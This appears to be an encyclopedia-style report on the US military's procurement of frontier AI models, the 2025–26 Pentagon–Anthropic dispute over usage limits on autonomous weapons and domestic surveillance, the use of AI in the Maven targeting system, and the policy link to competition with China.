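# The US Military, Frontier AI Companies and Competition with China

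## The companies, the Pentagon and the dispute of 2026

The United States military and intelligence agencies buy their most capable artificial intelligence from a small group of private companies, known as frontier AI companies or labs. These companies train general-purpose models on very large amounts of text and other data. The models can summarise intelligence reports, write software or help staff plan an operation. With access to other programs, they can also carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The companies sell the same models, or similar ones, to businesses and the public.

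Two disputes recur in the dealings between these companies and the government. The first is over who decides what the military may do with a company's model. It escalated in early 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the lab whose model it used most widely, because the company would not drop two limits on use. The second is over whether American and Chinese AI development is a race that the United States must win, and what risks winning it would justify. The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and that name appears in many quotations and court papers.

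### The companies and the offices they deal with

In July 2025 the Pentagon picked four companies to expand its use of advanced AI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). They were OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded the company in 2021 with other former leaders of OpenAI, and the two firms have been rivals since.

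The awards came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for introducing data and AI tools across the armed forces. Doug Matty, its head at the time, wanted commercial products for warfighting and intelligence as well as for ordinary office systems.

The argument over terms went to a more senior official, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael, a former Uber executive, is in effect the Pentagon's chief technologist. He led the talks with Anthropic, and a person familiar with them told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael wanted the government, rather than individual technology firms, to have the final say over how their technology is used. Michael's superior, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, made the final decision.

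Soldiers and analysts often use a model through a third party. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, has built other companies' models into the military software it runs, so a lab may have no direct contract for some of the most sensitive uses of its model.

### How a model reaches a military network

The July 2025 deals were prototype agreements, under which the military pays a company to build and test a trial version of a tool before deciding whether to buy it on a larger scale. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that the prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The report drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing.

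A company needs its own security clearance, separate from those of its employees, before it can support secret work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to the level of Top Secret. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the 27 August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, includes this among the facts that neither side contests. Cloud services need a further approval. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude at the highest levels available for sensitive but not secret information.

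A classified network is a government computer system cleared to hold secret information and kept apart from the public internet. The Pentagon also has unclassified tools. The best known is GenAI.mil, a portal where staff can use several commercial models. Classified and unclassified systems have different suppliers, security levels and ways of installing models, as Vincent explained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic was already well established on classified networks when it fell out with the Pentagon over GenAI.mil.

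The last element is the usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with a company's model. Anthropic had a special version for defence work. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, all with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers faced, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

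### From Project Maven to Claude

Eight years earlier, pressure from its own staff had led Google to decide against renewing its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on the project through a contractor in Virginia. Executives played the work down as a $9 million contract, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google then decided not to renew, as Castelino recounted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Some employees resigned, but reports differ on how many. Kelleher wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), while Gizmodo reported "several".

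On 7 June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles in which it renounced many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. The pledge was narrower than its later reputation suggests. Gizmodo noted at the time that Pichai remained open to working with the military on cybersecurity, search and rescue and other non-offensive projects. The Maven programme continued with other suppliers after Google left and grew into the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software through which many military users later worked with Claude.

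The companies then relaxed their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance. Anthropic loosened its terms for government customers but kept stricter ones for everyone else. By mid-2025 none of the four companies refused military work as such, and the open question was which uses, if any, a supplier could still rule out.

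American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington connected that use with "various military operations" in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the company offered Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). In August 2025 it agreed with the General Services Administration to supply all three branches of government.

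Michael, the under secretary, came to regard this head start as a purchasing failure. He told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had made itself "solely reliant on one model", which he considered a mistake even without the dispute because the leading company can change from month to month. The dependence also raised the stakes for both parties, since the Pentagon could not quickly stop using Claude and Anthropic had a lot to lose.

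### The dispute, autumn 2025 to March 2026

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department and the firms working for it use Claude for anything the law permits. The company gave up all but two of its restrictions. It would not permit the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, or for mass domestic surveillance, the bulk collection and analysis of data on Americans.

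Amodei and Michael argued the matter by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, exchanging draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted, which he presented as a judgment about how the models behave and fail, not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. The district court considered the correspondence respectful throughout. A meeting on 4 December later became a point of dispute. Michael has since declared that Anthropic's leaders there expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The government has emphasized this claim, but the court saw no evidence that the company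 sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

While the emails continued, Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. They had 180 days to comply, as the Oxford scholar Brianna Rosen noted in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. An exception for Anthropic would then have meant an exception to Hegseth's own policy.

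The argument also became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including in democracies. He made the same case to the *New York Times* on 12 February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

According to press reports, the US military used Claude in its January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Relying on those reports, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using its model, which alarmed officials and led to the demand for "all lawful purposes". If Anthropic's questions were about the Maduro raid, this account conflicts with the court's chronology, because the Pentagon had made its demand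 the previous autumn. The episode may still have hardened attitudes. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. Heck's account is the only detailed one, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding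 that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In the public statement, Amodei accepted that the military, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He also said the two threats were in tension, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. He again offered a smooth handover to another supplier.

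At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban reached far beyond defence work and would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplied the military from using Claude in its accounts department.

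Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for classified use. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that OpenAI had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and then had to amend the agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The timing was also awkward for the Pentagon, because the war with Iran was about to begin and Claude was widely used across military systems.

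Civilian agencies complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use.

The formal paperwork came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth made the determination under two statutes. One covered the Pentagon's own national security systems, and the other was a 2018 law on supply chains across the federal government. The letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post, since its legal effect was only to exclude the company from purchases for national security systems. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile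 with the letter, and the court later counted the inconsistency against the government.

On 5 March the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence suppliers. The same day, the Pentagon publicly cited "one fundamental principle", that it must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes and no vendor may insert itself into the chain of command. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message that had attacked OpenAI and the Pentagon.

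Contractors had to guess how far the ban went. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court ruled largely for the company in August, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), and Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had already been transferred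 away from Claude.

### The link to China

Officials link this quarrel to the dispute over China by stressing the need for speed. The January memorandum that imposed the "any lawful use" term was also a plan for "military AI dominance" over China. Rosen quotes its statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model reliably does what its makers and users intend. On that view, a supplier's restriction causes delay when the country has no time to spare. Anthropic accepts much of the premise. Amodei wrote of defeating "our autocratic adversaries", supported strong controls on chip exports, and said that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Critics of the exclusion also cited the rivalry with China, but against the Pentagon.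 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the designation "a gift to our adversaries". In a later interview, described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the under secretary threatened American labs with export controls, which Washington had until then aimed mainly at China.

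## What the companies supply and how the military uses it

### The July 2025 agreements

The four agreements of July 2025 oblige Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for the Pentagon and advise it on how to use them. The tools are meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work including logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". Each company can receive up to $200 million, but payment is not guaranteed. The four compete for task orders, which are separate jobs that the Pentagon commissions over time, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI* reports that the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award a month before the other three.

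Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from contract papers that The Intercept obtained with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Biddle found the same information-sharing clause in all four agreements. It allows the Pentagon to give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the department's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go next, which helps shape demand for their own services. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how US adversaries use AI.

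Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis. Google agreed to run seminars on the responsible use of AI. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, brought company staff much closer to operations by placing OpenAI engineers inside the military to help government employees install and use the company's models. These engineers can be posted to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region such as the Middle East.

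The contracts also call for the labs to forecast the risks of their coming models, on the reasoning that they see new developments first and can spare the Pentagon a "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favoured dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon may struggle to provide it. The Brennan Center reports in *Business of Military AI* that the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems, and it doubts that the department can get the data it needs from suppliers whose systems are proprietary.

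Large parts of the agreements remain secret. Later amendments added items to the Pentagon's purchases, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" with no legible text. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) points to another gap. OpenAI is to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security problems, but the only legible definition of that term, which asks for "minimal refusal rates", comes from a version that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call a draft.

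The amounts are also hard to determine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms with Pentagon work, not all of them frontier labs. The Pentagon now prefers contracts called Other Transaction agreements, which avoid much of the usual purchasing procedure. They save time, but one expert told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

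### From the company to the user

Before an analyst can use a model, the company prepares a version for government customers. A cloud provider then hosts it on approved servers, or a contractor builds it into software the military already runs. Security officials review the result before they allow it onto a classified system, and this review can be slow. An expert interviewed by Scientific American called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

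Anthropic got Claude onto classified systems sooner by working with Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), this partnership is why Claude spread so widely through the department and why its rivals were still behind on classified systems in early March 2026. The Pentagon also used Claude outside Palantir's software, to analyse imagery and other intelligence data under the $200 million pilot. Anthropic said in June 2025 that Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, refused less often when given classified material and was better at reading intelligence documents. OpenAI's models began to reach government users through Amazon's cloud in March 2026, as heise reported in *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

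Most Pentagon staff are more likely to encounter these models on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, though presumably far fewer use it regularly. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Vincent reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all cleared Impact Level 5, the department's security standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The standard covers data protection, so a model that meets it can still give wrong answers.

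Staff use the portal mostly for paperwork. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can upload files, group them into projects and set up custom chatbots for recurring jobs. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling in travel forms.

Officials who use GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed accounts of it in September 2026. One was so convinced of its value that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who warned against overselling the department's progress, pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This official said the portal had no programming interface to connect it to other software and no access to the email inbox. The official also could not build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps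 on their own, although the portal's task force had been training sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them in July. Perhaps only some users had the feature. These complaints are about how the Pentagon has installed the models and would apply whichever company supplied them.

### Maven in Venezuela and Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, is the most important destination for the companies' models on classified networks. Commanders and intelligence staff use it to combine information, find possible targets and plan strikes. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites sources who told The Washington Post that the system produces precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranks them by importance. Claude was one component of Maven, and Scientific American described its role as summarising information and stressed that it could not fire a weapon. Both accounts can be true, because Maven contains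 other software and a target list may draw on several parts of it.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made the most specific claim about what AI adds. In an October 2026 television interview, reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it in four hours with AI. If the 50 planners worked ordinary eight-hour days, his claim implies that AI cuts the labour to roughly a thousandth of what it was. Sankar rejected the idea that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process. But planning 1,000 strikes in four hours leaves about 14 seconds for each. Either other people examine the targets at another stage, which his description allows, or people spend little time examining them. Palantir sells the system,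 and no outside body has published a check of Sankar's figures.

Evidence about particular operations is uneven. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 is public record, but the evidence that Claude was used in it comes from press reports with unnamed sources. Futurism relays a report that the military used Maven in Venezuela. These accounts are consistent, because Claude was then part of Maven, but they do not establish what Claude did. It may have helped plan the raid, or summarised background intelligence that had little effect on the outcome.

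The evidence for Iran is stronger. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude in the campaign for purposes that included "target identification". Two people familiar with the technology confirmed to the *Guide* that the military was using it in the war. CBS News reported the same, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). That title is a little misleading, since the president's order had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

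Officials have since confirmed part of this on the record. Michael, the under secretary, said in September that troops working in Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model, which implies that they had used both. It is therefore safe to say that Claude was working inside Maven when the war began. So far, only unnamed sources have described its exact role in choosing targets.

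On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 120 children, according to press reports, and a United Nations mission put the total number of deaths at 157. The mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike.

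Even if Maven did recommend the school, the recommendation may not have come from a language model. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played any part in the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. The military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

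The campaign is good evidence that Maven let the military strike faster, but much weaker evidence that this brought any strategic benefit. Nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to enter the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the targeting systems maximise the number of strikes but cannot be used to judge whether more strikes will bring victory, and that leaders had confused striking more with winning.

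### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude when it ordered the phase-out. Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. xAI had just signed an agreement to bring Grok onto classified systems, but sources doubted that Grok could do the same work, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published two weeks before the order, had already quoted a senior official as saying that any break would require "an orderly replacement".

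Some parts of the military moved quickly to drop Claude. On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, in an interview published as *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Elsewhere the work was slower, because technicians had to remove the connections between Claude and other software one at a time. Analysts also had to learn a new tool. Scientific American pointed out that every model makes its own kinds of mistake, and people who had used Claude for months had learned to recognise Claude's.

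On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' technology on its classified networks. DW listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud providers, while Reflection is a start-up that makes open models. The Pentagon had favoured one model, and the agreements gave it several to choose from, as well as a choice of places to run them.

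Some companies in the announcement had active contracts and others had agreements that still awaited a formal contract, a Pentagon official told the Miami Herald. The department did not disclose what it was paying. The tools are for "lawful operational use". One company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had still released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts or how the military uses the tools.

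Reports disagree on when the replacement ended. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* reports that nearly 100 per cent of military systems had already moved off Anthropic's AI. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, against an original target of the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Six days later, Sankar confirmed that Claude had "already been replaced". The replacement therefore took about seven months, roughly a month longer than planned.

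Maven's users now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run on their own computers. Michael said that users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude, and Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Neither gave measurements, and both have reasons to say this, since Michael pressed for the exclusion and Palantir needs to keep its largest customers confident. Still, the military changed the model inside its main targeting system during a war without any publicly known breakdown, which weakens the claim that it could not do without Claude. It also leaves Palantir in a strong position, because the military kept using Maven after the models changed. Palantir still works with Anthropic, and Sankar told an interviewer that he did not regret the partnership (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO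 says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

### Contact outside the contracts

The companies and the government also have ties that don't involve purchases. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. Sankar was one, along with OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief. They were to advise the Army on technology part-time while keeping their jobs. The arrangement gives the Army expertise it could hardly hire, but it creates an obvious conflict of interest when the officers' employers bid for Army contracts.

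Government testing of new models began at a civilian agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a Commerce Department institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before their release. The testing was meant to study capabilities and risks, not to approve products for military use.

Anthropic's newer models still mattered in Washington after the Pentagon excluded the company. According to Harici, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can identify software vulnerabilities, had caused chaos within the Trump administration. Such a model concerns security agencies even if they do not buy it, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in government systems, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws first.

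At the end of September President Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael among the members, along with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI.

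The task force will consult companies, consumer and public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. One of its aims is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Hegseth and Michael, the officials who excluded Anthropic, who will now help advise the president on the government's overall role in AI.

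## The government's case that the military decides, within the law

Hegseth, Michael and their supporters hold that a company selling software to the military should not add prohibitions to those already in the law. They accept that the military needs limits, but think these should come from Congress and the department's own rules, with commanders applying them. Michael said in February 2026 that the government's existing safeguards should be enough, Breaking Defense reported. An "any lawful use" term restrains the military only as far as the law does, so the strength of the argument depends on what the law forbids.

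### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

This view became purchasing policy in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in Hegseth's name on 9 January. Hegseth ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first". He said military AI would remain a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The public text names no rival country, only "our adversaries", over whom Hegseth believed the United States already had a lead.

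Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology firms together to test new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence less static. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mainly for office work. Agent Network comes closest to what Anthropic refused, because an agent that completed the kill chain without a person's decision would be a fully autonomous weapon. Hegseth did not specify whether a person must approve an attack.

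Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael's office set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning internal rules that no Act of Congress imposes. Hegseth wanted obstacles removed in several areas, including testing and certification. This bears on the claim that government safeguards are enough, because officials can set aside a safeguard that exists only as department policy. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

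Hegseth put the danger of moving slowly above that of "imperfect alignment" without estimating either risk. His reasoning has some force, because delay can also be dangerous in a war. Troops who wait another year for a tool that detects incoming missiles are in danger during that year. But a faulty model can also kill people, and the memorandum contains nothing to help officials decide when a model is too unreliable to use.

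The order on contracts comes in a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", where Hegseth promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He also required models to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which the "any lawful use" clause is meant to ensure. According to Air University, he defined responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX on 12 January as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" used securely and within the law.

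Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memorandum omits the department's own ethical principles for AI. The memorandum also leaves in place the department's older preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons but does not explain how that fits with the new clause, so commanders could reasonably disagree about how to read the two together.

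### Who answers for the use of force

The memorandum gives almost no reason why a supplier's limits are wrong in principle. During the dispute, officials and their supporters gave one that starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, and a commander who gives an unlawful order can face trial. When Hegseth announced the exclusion, he wrote that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to decide.

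Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, put the argument more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court in Washington took a similar view when it upheld the exclusion in September. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

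The government can make this argument even if Anthropic's two limits are sensible. If one company may forbid a lawful use it considers dangerous, another could forbid using its model to help an ally it dislikes. American military policy would then depend partly on which company had the best model that year.

One objection to the government's case is that accountable officials agree to any limit the Pentagon accepts in a contract, and they can refuse to renew it. The government replies that a limit signed in peacetime binds later commanders, who had no say in it and face situations that nobody foresaw. That is a fair point, though it applies to every long contract the Pentagon signs.

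Keeping suppliers out of the decision also does not guarantee that a commander really makes it. In the National Defense University essay *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) agree that responsibility should stay with command authority, but they warn that AI systems filter the options a commander sees and that faster decisions can obscure who is accountable for them. They also think pressure to adopt AI quickly can leave less room for evaluating it.

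The government had little outside support in court. Thayer's institute filed the only outside brief on its side in the Washington case, while the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 for Anthropic. One of the 15 came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from a former defence secretary, Leon Panetta, and a think tank. But the case was about the exclusion, and a retired general could oppose that and still believe that suppliers should not set limits on military operations.

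### Limits in the middle of a battle

Michael's own complaint was more practical. He took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, read the existing agreements and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told Pirate Wires (2026). By his account, Anthropic's terms barred the military even from planning a missile or bomb strike, and he thought they would suit a car insurer better. If he read them correctly, they were a serious problem for a military customer, but Anthropic later dropped all but two of its restrictions.

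Michael tested the remaining restrictions with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, too many for people to shoot down, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. Michael also raised Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space, which would have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon before any person could react. He argued that officials could not list every such case in advance: "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." A Pentagon official likewise told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

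Missile defence is the government's best example, because requiring a human decision on each shot could mean losing the base. It is also where the two sides were closest. Michael himself said that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for the drone swarm and was amenable on Golden Dome. A standing exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones would have covered all three scenarios. The real strength of Michael's argument is that such an exception would not have covered a case nobody had thought of.

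Michael found the limit on surveillance just as hard to apply. Amodei worried that the government could buy commercially available data and use AI to infer citizens' attitudes and loyalties. Michael replied that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and that the Pentagon uses purchased data to adapt its AI tools and improve its intelligence. "We're not the FBI," he said. The comparison with the companies is only partly convincing, because the government has powers over citizens that a company lacks. But he was right that a ban on mass surveillance needs to specify which uses of purchased data it covers.

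### The complaint about telephone calls

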